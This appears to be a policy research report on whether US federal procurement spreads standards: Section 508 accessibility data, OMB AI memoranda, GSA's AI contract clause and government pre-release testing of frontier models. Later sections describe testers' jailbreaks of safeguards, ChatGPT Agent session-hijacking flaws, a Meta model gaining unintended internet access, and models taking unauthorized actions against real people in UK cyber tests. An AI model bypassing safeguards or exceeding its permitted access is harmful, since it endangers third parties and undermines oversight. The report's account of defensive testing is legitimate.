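In the 2025 assessment, eight agencies reported 979 current cases in which they had used the exception to authorize the product that best met the standards. Eight agencies reported only 45 cases of undue burden. The true totals are probably higher, because about half of the agencies had no system for tracking exceptions.

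Researchers could test Tillipman's claim directly by comparing products from before and after June 2001. For example, they could check the 1999 and 2003 versions of the same programs against the same accessibility standards. If the law caused the change, products with many federal customers should have improved more than those with few. Yukins, Ruby and Tillipman cite no such comparison.

### Are agencies' own systems accessible?

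Federal agencies often fall short of the accessibility standards themselves, which makes them a weak example for companies. The General Services Administration assesses agencies' compliance every year under a 2022 law. For fiscal 2025, 60 agencies submitted data and 43 didn't respond. The average score for how well agencies' technology met the standards was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Only 37 percent of the agencies' most viewed public web pages and 41 percent of their most viewed internal pages fully met the standards. The fiscal 2024 figures were 23 and 20 percent, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. But GSA warns against reading the difference as an improvement, because fewer agencies took part and the reporting rules had changed.

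Web pages may also be a poor guide to commercial products, since agencies write many of the pages themselves. The results for software are more relevant. Twenty-seven agencies estimated that they had about 47,000 pieces of software and had tested 5 percent of them in the past year. Only 47 percent of the tested software fully met the standards, more than two decades after they took effect. The agencies may not have tested a typical selection, however, and a program with one minor fault counts as a failure.

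The problem is largely enforcement. Although 48 percent of the agencies almost always included accessibility requirements when inviting bids, only 30 percent almost always checked what the vendor delivered. Disabled people rarely use their right to complain. In one year, 15 agencies received a total of 136 complaints. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) credits agencies with better purchasing practices but says that the government is still failing to meet its legal obligations.

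### Most popular websites still fail

Websites provide the best evidence on whether accessibility has spread across the market. WebAIM, an organization that promotes web accessibility, runs an automated test each year on the home pages of the million most popular sites. In 2025 it found WCAG failures on 94.8 percent of them, down from 97.8 percent in 2019 (WebAIM 2025). Ott's *This still not for everyone* reports that the figure rose to 95.9 percent in 2026. The average number of errors per page also rose, from 51 to 56.1, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026).

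The test is strict because a single error counts as a failure. About a third of the pages in 2025 had ten errors or fewer. But a page can pass and still have problems, because automated tools detect only 30 to 40 percent of them, according to Microassist. For example, a program can detect whether an image has a text description, but not always whether the description is useful.

Many of the failures would be easy to fix. In 2025, 79 percent of pages had text that didn't stand out enough from its background, and 56 percent had images without text descriptions. Software can detect both problems, so they are probably common more because accessibility is a low priority than because it is technically difficult.

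US government pages had far fewer errors than commercial ones in the 2025 test:

| Web address ending | Home pages tested | Average errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| .gov | 1,967 | 19.6 |
| .edu | 3,325 | 23.6 |
| .org | 48,191 | 37.3 |
| .com | 435,998 | 49.8 |

The difference between .gov and .com suggests accessibility rules may help government sites but haven't brought commercial sites up to the same level. However, many .gov addresses belong to states and cities, which have other legal duties. Commercial pages also often carry ads, and for most of the common advertising systems, WebAIM found more errors on pages that used them. The .edu figure could be low because universities adopted federal purchasing practices, but disability law also applies to universities directly.

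These results don't refute Tillipman's claim about suppliers, because most of the million sites belong to organizations that don't sell technology to the US government, and a company could sell accessible software while neglecting its own home page. The survey also began 18 years after the federal standards took effect, so it can't be used to tell whether websites were even less accessible before the standards. But if the federal baseline had become the market baseline, as Tillipman writes, far fewer popular sites should fail.

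Companies can also adopt accessibility tools without making their sites more accessible. WebAIM found that the use of ARIA, a set of code labels that help screen-reading software interpret a page, grew almost fivefold between 2019 and 2025. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA are more complex, so the labels may not have caused the extra errors. Even so, the number of pages that use ARIA would be a misleading measure of progress.

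### Other reasons to make technology accessible

Several other laws could explain accessibility improvements in commercial technology. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers private businesses that serve the public, whether or not they sell to the government. In July 2000, before the Section 508 standards were final, the National Federation of the Blind dropped an ADA lawsuit against America Online after the company agreed to do more to improve accessibility.

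Courts were at first reluctant to apply the ADA to websites, and in 2002 a federal court in Florida ruled that the ADA didn't require Southwest Airlines to have an accessible site. Disabled customers have since sued many companies over their websites, including many retailers. These lawsuits are more likely than a federal purchasing rule to have caused changes at an online shop. Yet shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors in WebAIM's 2025 test, the most of any category, so lawsuits haven't made online shopping accessible either.

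The ADA is partly a result of earlier government practice. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 had already banned disability discrimination in federal agencies and federally funded programmes, and supporters of the ADA argued that it would extend this existing rule to private businesses. The earlier rule therefore reached private companies through legislation rather than purchasing.

Telephones in particular may have become more accessible because of communications law rather than federal purchasing rules. A 1988 law addressed whether phones worked with hearing aids, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 included broader accessibility requirements. The manufacturer in Liikanen's speech nonetheless named Section 508 as its main reason for making its products more accessible. For phones sold in the United States, the effects of purchasing rules and communications law would be hard to separate without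 the company's internal records.

European rules also give international companies a reason to make accessible products. But in his 2003 speech, Liikanen cited Section 508 when he suggested that Europe strengthen the accessibility requirements in its own public purchasing. If Section 508 influenced Europe's later purchasing standard, it is indirectly responsible for some of that standard's effects.

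The European Accessibility Act, which took effect on 28 June 2025, goes further by imposing duties on private businesses. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports that WebAIM's results worsened in its next scan, in February 2026. Eight months is a short time to rebuild websites, and the scan includes many sites that don't serve European customers. Still, the results give little reason to expect even a binding law to make the web more accessible quickly.

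Companies also have commercial reasons to make accessible products. Ruby expected demand for them to grow as baby boomers developed problems with sight, hearing and dexterity. Features for disabled people can also help other customers. For example, captions help someone watching a video in a noisy room.

The rival explanations matter more for commercial software and devices, which may have become considerably more accessible since 2001, than for websites, which have improved little since 2019. Without measurements from before the law, we can't tell how much of any improvement in software and devices Section 508 caused.

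### The paperwork spread further than the accessibility

The evidence supports Tillipman's claim about documentation better than the claim about products. Several sources describe buyers outside the federal government asking for VPATs. The direct evidence that Section 508 changed what companies sold is mainly Microsoft's account and the unnamed phone maker's remark.

GSA's assessment shows that even within the government, good documentation doesn't guarantee accessible technology. Agencies scored well on purchasing, averaging 3.44 out of 5, but those scores had no meaningful correlation with the share of tested technology that met the standards. Scores for testing products and fixing faults had a moderate positive correlation with that share. The agencies reported their own results, and those that test more of their technology tend to find more problems, so the true relationships could be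 stronger or weaker.

A standard form describing how a developer evaluated an AI model could spread the way the VPAT did. Once a developer had completed the form for a government agency, banks and hospitals could ask for copies. The form would give customers more information than they have now, but a developer could complete it without making the model any safer.

GSA now recommends that agencies verify vendors' claims, reject products that don't meet the standards, and write contracts that make vendors fix faults at their own expense. It is also building a central collection of accessibility reports so that agencies can share them. If agencies followed these recommendations, an inaccurate VPAT could cost a vendor money, and fixing the product would be safer than overstating its accessibility.

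## What do federal agencies now require of the AI they buy?

OMB has set rules on AI for federal agencies since 2024. Standard AI clauses for suppliers followed in 2026, first from the Energy Department and then from GSA. Agencies may not always follow the OMB rules, since many federal websites and programs still fail the government's own accessibility standards.

### Rules for agencies' own use

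M-24-10, OMB's 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt them, subject to extensions and waivers. The Trump administration's replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and gave agencies another year. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

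- test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use
- assess its likely impact in writing
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it and make sure a human can intervene
- give people a way to appeal decisions that affect them
- seek feedback from users and the public

An agency that can't comply has to stop using the system. However, its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. M-25-21 also exempts small pilots that meet certain conditions.

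Agencies usually can't inspect the code or training data of a commercial model, so M-25-21 lets them test it by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. An agency can therefore meet the testing rule for a frontier model without the developer changing anything.

Outsiders depend heavily on agencies' own reports to know how many met the April 2026 deadline, because each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, runs the tests and grants the waivers. Self-reporting can be incomplete. In GSA's accessibility assessment, for example, many agencies reported nothing.

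Agencies also use AI in their purchasing. According to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026), no federal acquisition rule governs how they may use it to evaluate bids. A company could therefore have to document its AI for an agency that has no equivalent acquisition rule for the AI it uses to evaluate the company's bid.

### Rules for agencies that buy AI

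OMB first tried to extend its rules on AI use to contracts in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). Agencies had to identify every contract connected with rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and make those contracts comply a month later. The memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors", according to a footnote, so suppliers were affected only once an agency changed their contracts.

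It also didn't apply to intelligence agencies, components of national security systems, or AI that a contractor happened to use while doing other work. Common commercial products with some AI inside were exempt too. Young's example was a word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling. The same word processor would probably be covered if the agency ordered a customized version or bought it mainly for its AI.

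For most other AI contracts, M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum's date of 24 September 2024. OMB replaced it on 3 April, so the general rules were in force for eleven days. Suppliers had known since January, when President Trump ordered OMB to revise both memoranda, that the rules were unlikely to last. It would be unreasonable to expect M-24-18 to produce any lasting change in private behaviour, and its failure to do so would be weak evidence on whether procurement requirements can spread.

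The Biden-era rules contained one recommendation aimed at something like frontier risk. M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI, particularly the most capable general-purpose models, to require adequate testing and to ask vendors for their results, including those from red-teaming for discriminatory, misleading, unsafe or deceptive outputs. The recommendation was not binding, and it lapsed when OMB replaced the memorandum.

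M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18, focuses on protecting the government as a customer. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and must avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. They should also be able to monitor how well a product performs. The rules still include testing, but mainly to check whether the system works for the agency's purpose.

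### The "unbiased AI principles"

The most direct federal requirement for how models behave concerns political neutrality. Trump's July 2025 order set out two "unbiased AI principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

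The Energy Department's clause made these principles binding on its contractors and their subcontractors. GSA initially moved toward a similar requirement. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* identifies neutrality as the only area where GSA's June 2026 draft was stricter than the previous one.

The final version is much weaker. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". That wording is almost identical to the order's first principle, truth-seeking. GSA in effect kept that principle but required only reasonable efforts to meet it, and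 dropped most of the second.

The clause keeps part of the second principle by letting the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that a contractor must also hand over documentation and testing methods connected with the principles if the government asks, even though the clause no longer lists the principles.

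### How the GSA clause took effect

GSA's clause (552.239-7001) probably matters more than the Energy Department's because other agencies buy through contracts that GSA runs. Holland & Knight (2026) trace the clause to a draft that GSA circulated in January 2026. GSA followed with an informal draft in March that included a ban on refusals, then a formal proposal on 17 June. It received more than 75 comments over the summer.

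GSA then issued the clause before going through the usual rulemaking process, using a class deviation, which is an authorized departure from its own purchasing regulations. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, and that formal rulemaking with public comment comes later.

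GSA's contracting officers could use the AI clause immediately and had to use it in new solicitations from 19 October 2026. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, but if they do, Koses requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor should get something in return for accepting the new terms. An AI contract signed in 2025 could therefore run for years without the clause. GSA planned to reach many existing suppliers through a November update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts with terms GSA has already negotiated.

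#### What the clause covers

According to the law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley Rein, 2026), the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, AI agent, productivity tool or similar product in which an LLM is a material feature and receives or produces government data. The clause does not apply if only the contractor uses the LLM internally, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's LLM features.

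M-24-18 exempted many ordinary office programs, and the Energy Department's clause may do so too. GSA's clause expressly includes document and productivity tools, so it could apply to a commercial office suite once the suite's AI assistant becomes a material feature. GSA's clause is therefore more likely than the Energy Department's to cover products that private companies also use.

Most of the main terms concern the government's data or the product it has bought:

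| What the contractor must do | What the term reaches | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delete government data when the contract closes | Government data | Required, unless the government directs otherwise in writing |
| Make the model answer factual questions accurately | Model outputs, and to some extent training | Reasonable efforts |
| Report a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful | Deployed product | Required within seven days of identifying the change |
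| Help the government run its own tests | Deployed product | Best efforts |
| Offer access to a replacement model before switching | Deployed product | Reasonable efforts |
| Provide a record of an AI agent's steps | Deployed product | Only for steps the system performs and records |
| Report a material violation of the clause | Any of the above | Required within 72 hours |

#### Government data

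The data terms are the most detailed. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything custom-built for the government, and document the deletion. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that this explicitly includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", as well as backups. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a task, and the resulting model can retain some of the data used in that training.

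The clause also protects "government usage context", information that exists because the government used the LLM and that reveals how the government works. The definition covers records that reveal something only when combined. For example, if an antitrust office suddenly sent hundreds of questions about one company, the developer could guess from their timing and subject that an investigation had begun, even if no single question disclosed it.

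These terms override a vendor's standard conditions, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. But a developer can apply them only to government accounts and handle other customers' data as before. Many of the records exist only because the government is the customer, so the developer has no direct equivalent to extend to other customers.

#### The deployed product

The terms for the deployed product are closer to the practices that advocates hope will spread. A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government after identifying a material change that weakens the product's guardrails or behavioural constraints, materially increases bias or makes its answers worse. Zava adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. Because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, the government could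 already have been using the altered product for some time.

The government can also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, so an agency that suspects a model has become less accurate can check. This is an improvement on the software attestation, which came without evidence. An agency can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft would have allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

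Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to provide the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version, so the agency can run the same tests on both. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded actions, the sources the agent retrieved and which model handled each request. The clause states that this record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the product can't yet produce the record, the contractor can offer an interim method while it tries to add that capability.

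Commercial customers could benefit if an agency found a weakness in a model they both use and the developer fixed it for everyone. But the clause gives only the government the right to be notified, so a bank using the same model might never learn that the model's guardrails had become weaker.

### How far down the supply chain does it go?

Companies that sell AI products to the government often build them on someone else's model. The June draft dealt with this by defining four roles, including LLM developer and LLM service provider, each with its own flow-down clause. Jenner & Block pointed out that some AI providers "may not even know they are supporting a federal contract".

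GSA dropped the four roles. According to Wiley Rein, the final clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM processing government data under the contract. The clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that itself handles such data. Will reports that Nvidia argued for this approach during the comment period, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

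The change makes sense for data protection, but it makes the clause less useful for influencing frontier developers. If a developer runs its model on its own servers and receives an agency's prompts, it handles government data and the clause should apply to it. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees the prompts, the developer appears to fall outside the definition. But the developer, not the cloud company, decides how to train the model and which dangerous capabilities to test for.

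The main contractor remains responsible either way and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can show compliance through its flow-down terms, its vetting records and the subcontractors' attestations. Unless the contractor checks these attestations, they have the same weakness as those for secure software.

When another company decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning of the decision and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. An integrator selling a product built on a frontier model can't keep the old model running for an agency if the developer has switched it off.

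The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, complained in August that the draft's flow-down terms were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download (PSC, 2026). A contractor can use such a model without dealing with its developer. In the final clause, GSA excused contractors from passing down foreign-control requirements for certain open-source components and for fully open models, which publish their code and data as well as their weights. The exception does not cover models that publish only their weights.

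### Dangerous capabilities are almost absent

None of the terms that Wiley Rein, Will and Zava describe requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The terms also don't require a developer to test for loss of control, protect the weights of its commercial models from theft, or delay releasing a model that its own tests suggest is dangerous.

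The government can assess a model for "safety" and any other factors it chooses, so an agency with the expertise could test whether a model will help with weapons. But the clause doesn't require any agency to do this, and any test would cover a product already in use. The government would also learn from the seven-day notice if a developer loosened the safeguards that stop a model from giving weapons advice.

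That notice covers weaker guardrails but not stronger capabilities. An update could make a model far better at finding exploitable flaws in software while the model still refuses the same requests and answers more accurately. The model would then be more dangerous in the hands of anyone who got around its safeguards, but the developer would have no reason to send a notice because nothing had degraded.

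The clause applies to training mainly through the duty to "design, train, and configure" a model for factual accuracy. A company that builds on another firm's model normally can't retrain it, so reasonable efforts may only mean writing better instructions for it or choosing a different model. A frontier developer selling directly to the government could do more, but it already had commercial reasons to make its models accurate.

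GSA's focus is reasonable, since the clause's title refers to safeguarding data and a purchasing agency has good reason to care first about its own information and whether the product works. OMB's rules have a similar focus. The federal tests for dangerous capabilities are instead part of CAISI's agreements and the voluntary framework of June 2026. But anyone who expects ordinary AI purchasing to spread frontier safety practices to private companies has to explain how it could do so when the contracts don't require those practices.

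### Reactions to the final clause

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to the June draft, including to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

The draft already included some concessions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets in the documentation rules and a cap on what a contractor would owe for decommissioning a system. The final clause sets that cap at 25 percent of the affected order's value after a termination for cause.

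The changes satisfied some critics but not all. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that it saw "many improvements" but also several terms that could still keep companies out of the government market. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined, so it isn't clear whether they still object.

Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Tillipman thinks the changes show how unworkable the neutrality requirement is, "both technically and contractually", although the president's order limits how far GSA can retreat from it. Tillipman also welcomed the definition of government usage context, which closely resembles a test Tillipman proposed at a GSA listening session in July.

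Civil society groups were relieved but wary. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement and said it left "less opportunity for political weaponization", but thought an official could still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor politically. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing models for bias but worried that no one knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An agency could label material it dislikes as ideological and refuse to work with the company.

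Their concern seems justified, because the clause lets the government choose what it tests for and suspend a model whenever it likes. The same breadth would let a future administration test for dangerous capabilities without rewriting the clause. A narrower list of tests would better protect vendors from political pressure, but it should probably name dangerous capabilities if the government wants to test for them.

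The reactions were mostly about neutrality, data and cost. Private customers have also begun to get advice to ask for some of the same terms. Zava, who writes about technology management, advises companies to copy the structure of the clause when they renew AI contracts, especially the right to test a replacement model before the vendor retires the old one. If many customers did so, the practice could spread well beyond federal suppliers.

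So far this is one writer's advice, and the first cases may be hard to interpret. On 30 September 2026, before the clause became mandatory, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November and recommended a successor. That 61-day notice was about twice the clause's minimum period for testing a major new version. If Anthropic gives commercial customers similar notice next year, it will probably be continuing its existing practice rather than following the GSA clause.

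## Has government testing changed how frontier developers evaluate and red-team their models?

Federal purchasing rules hardly mention dangerous capabilities, but government testers have examined frontier models directly since 2024. The testers work closely with the companies' own staff, so if a government practice has influenced how frontier developers test their models, it probably did so through this work.

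### Developers started first

Developers were red-teaming language models before the US or British government had an office for testing them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one model to write questions that might provoke harmful replies from another. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had people attack models of several sizes, and released nearly 39,000 of the attempts alongside *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

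In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, both internally and with outside experts. Some developers were already doing this by choice. The promise covered only models more capable than those already on the market. It didn't specify how much testing was enough, and it set no penalty for falling short.

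The British government then asked developers about their practices ahead of its AI safety summit. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covers nine topics, including red-teaming, evaluation and the security of model weights. Officials were learning from the companies at that stage. A month later, Britain and the United States both announced institutes that would test models themselves.

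OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute, now CAISI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That November, the two institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed government testing agreements in May 2026. Google DeepMind had published its own tests for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, more than two years earlier, so the agreement can't be why it began such testing. Meta was not among the five developers with announced agreements, but it also used outside testers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a Meta model gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation involving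 the testing company Irregular.

Neither example rules out government influence, because Google and Meta had both made the 2023 promise and some state and EU laws now require evaluation. But developers didn't need government testers to start evaluating their own models. The remaining question is whether those testers improved the companies' work.

### What CAISI does

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

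Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what an attacker would gain by getting past them. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack might still be able to carry one out. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need the version that customers will use.

Government testers can also draw on knowledge that companies mostly lack, such as classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. This is probably their most distinctive contribution, because developers can hire skilled red teamers but can't easily find ones with this knowledge.

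CAISI has little formal power over what developers do after it tests their models. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer can learn of a weakness and release the model anyway.

Tillipman notes that CAISI also agreed in March 2026 to support the evaluation needs of USAi, the GSA platform where agencies test and adopt AI. This could give agencies better evidence about the models they buy. But it won't necessarily bring tests for dangerous capabilities into purchasing, because an agency choosing a model to summarize documents mostly needs to know whether the summaries are accurate.

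By November 2026 the office, still better known by its older name, CAISI, had been renamed again. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among the office's tasks.

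### Weaknesses that government testers found

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. These accounts and a system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) describe three cases in which testing led to a fix.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US and UK governments access to its systems at several stages of development. The testers built a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that technique.

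CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 credits the British institute with finding several ways around the model's refusals. A separate monitoring system flagged the output in most of these cases, but one technique evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was patching that technique.

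These fixes also benefited people outside government because they went into products that ordinary customers use. By that measure, a few weeks of testing did more for commercial users than nearly two years of the software attestation can be shown to have done.

The best evidence that government testing has changed how companies look for flaws, and not just which flaws they fix, is the access they have given testers. According to Anthropic, its relationship with the government testers began as consultations and grew into continuing tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that the testers received non-public configurations and internal security information. OpenAI likewise gave the British institute prototype safeguards and details of its monitoring system. Showing outsiders unfinished defences demands more of a company than handing over a finished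 model for a week.

The developers themselves reported all three cases, and they had a reason to publish successes. If a developer ignored a weakness that testers reported, the public would probably never hear about it.

#### What do the developers credit to government?

The GPT-5 system card is unusually useful because it separates the British testers' findings from those of others. Developers often acknowledge outside testers only in general terms. For example, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both government institutes and the nonprofit METR as external evaluators but does not describe what each contributed.

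Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same limitation. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the British institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the safeguards. Government staff could have been essential if they did most of that work, but if they did only a small part, Anthropic might have reached the same result without them.

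To measure the government's contribution, a developer could give the same model to several teams at once and record which weaknesses only the government testers found. It could publish only the counts.

#### Influence in both directions

Government testers also depend on the companies. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. It also offered evaluations and tools that officials could use on other developers' models. If officials accept, part of what appears to be a government standard will have come from Anthropic.

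Government testers also don't always set a better example. Nolan reports that during British cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Developers had similar failures in their own tests that summer, so both were still learning how to contain the models they tested.

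Government access to models can also shrink. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026, though eWeek reports that the testers were to receive it later. Testing after release can still find problems, but by then people are already using the model. Anthropic had worked with the institute for about two years, which suggests that giving it access before release had not become a settled obligation even for an established partner.

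### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a second channel for government testing. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets out a process with four main parts:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks that measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
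3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. The final version also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

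The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also looks at biological and chemical weapons. The NSA's benchmarks would therefore give no reason to treat a model as covered if it were unremarkable at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

#### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing internally and sharing results with other agencies.

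Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, criticized the halt. He argued that open findings help other researchers and developers, and asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but wanted the two agencies to work together.

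CAISI published again in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with American models released several months earlier. So the halt either was temporary or never covered Chinese models. The assessment doesn't show whether CAISI can publish its findings on the newest American models. Other American developers could learn the most from those findings.

### Could purchasing make the framework compulsory?

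Tillipman describes three ways in which federal buyers could make participation compulsory, even though the order creates no licence:

- **A statute.** Congress could write the requirement into purchasing law, as it did for accessibility.
- **A formal executive rule.** OMB could issue a memorandum, which officials would turn into contract clauses, as they did with the order on political neutrality.
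- **An informal preference.** An agency could use participation as a discriminator when it rates bids, without any general rule.

Most agencies can't judge the cyber capabilities of a frontier model, so they have a reason to prefer one whose developer has cooperated with the NSA. An official would find that choice easier to defend. Tillipman stresses that a "covered" designation is a warning about risk, not an endorsement, but a developer could still advertise that it had been through the process.

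Tillipman expects such preferences to become firmer requirements, as FedRAMP did when it went from OMB guidance to law. Developers also have reasons to cooperate early. They want federal business, and Tillipman thinks the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already shown them the consequences of defying the government.

The administration says participation is voluntary. In the order, Trump presented the policy as collaboration with industry and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the finished framework also cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

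The disclaimer doesn't really answer Tillipman, because it concerns permission to develop or release a model. An agency could refuse to buy from developers outside the framework, and those developers would still be free to sell to everyone else. Answering Tillipman would take evidence that agencies don't use participation when they choose suppliers.

The visible evidence so far supports the administration's position, since none of the main terms in GSA's AI clause requires a developer to join the framework. But a preference for developers that have joined could appear in a single solicitation, where it would attract much less attention, and the administration hasn't had long to write a formal rule.

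If Tillipman is right, the effect could spread further than FedRAMP's did, because pre-release testing happens before the developer builds separate government and commercial products from the model.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without using the framework or a contract. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

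On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models because it considered them unsafe for the public (PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*).

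The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including some much less capable ones, and all could produce the same demonstration.

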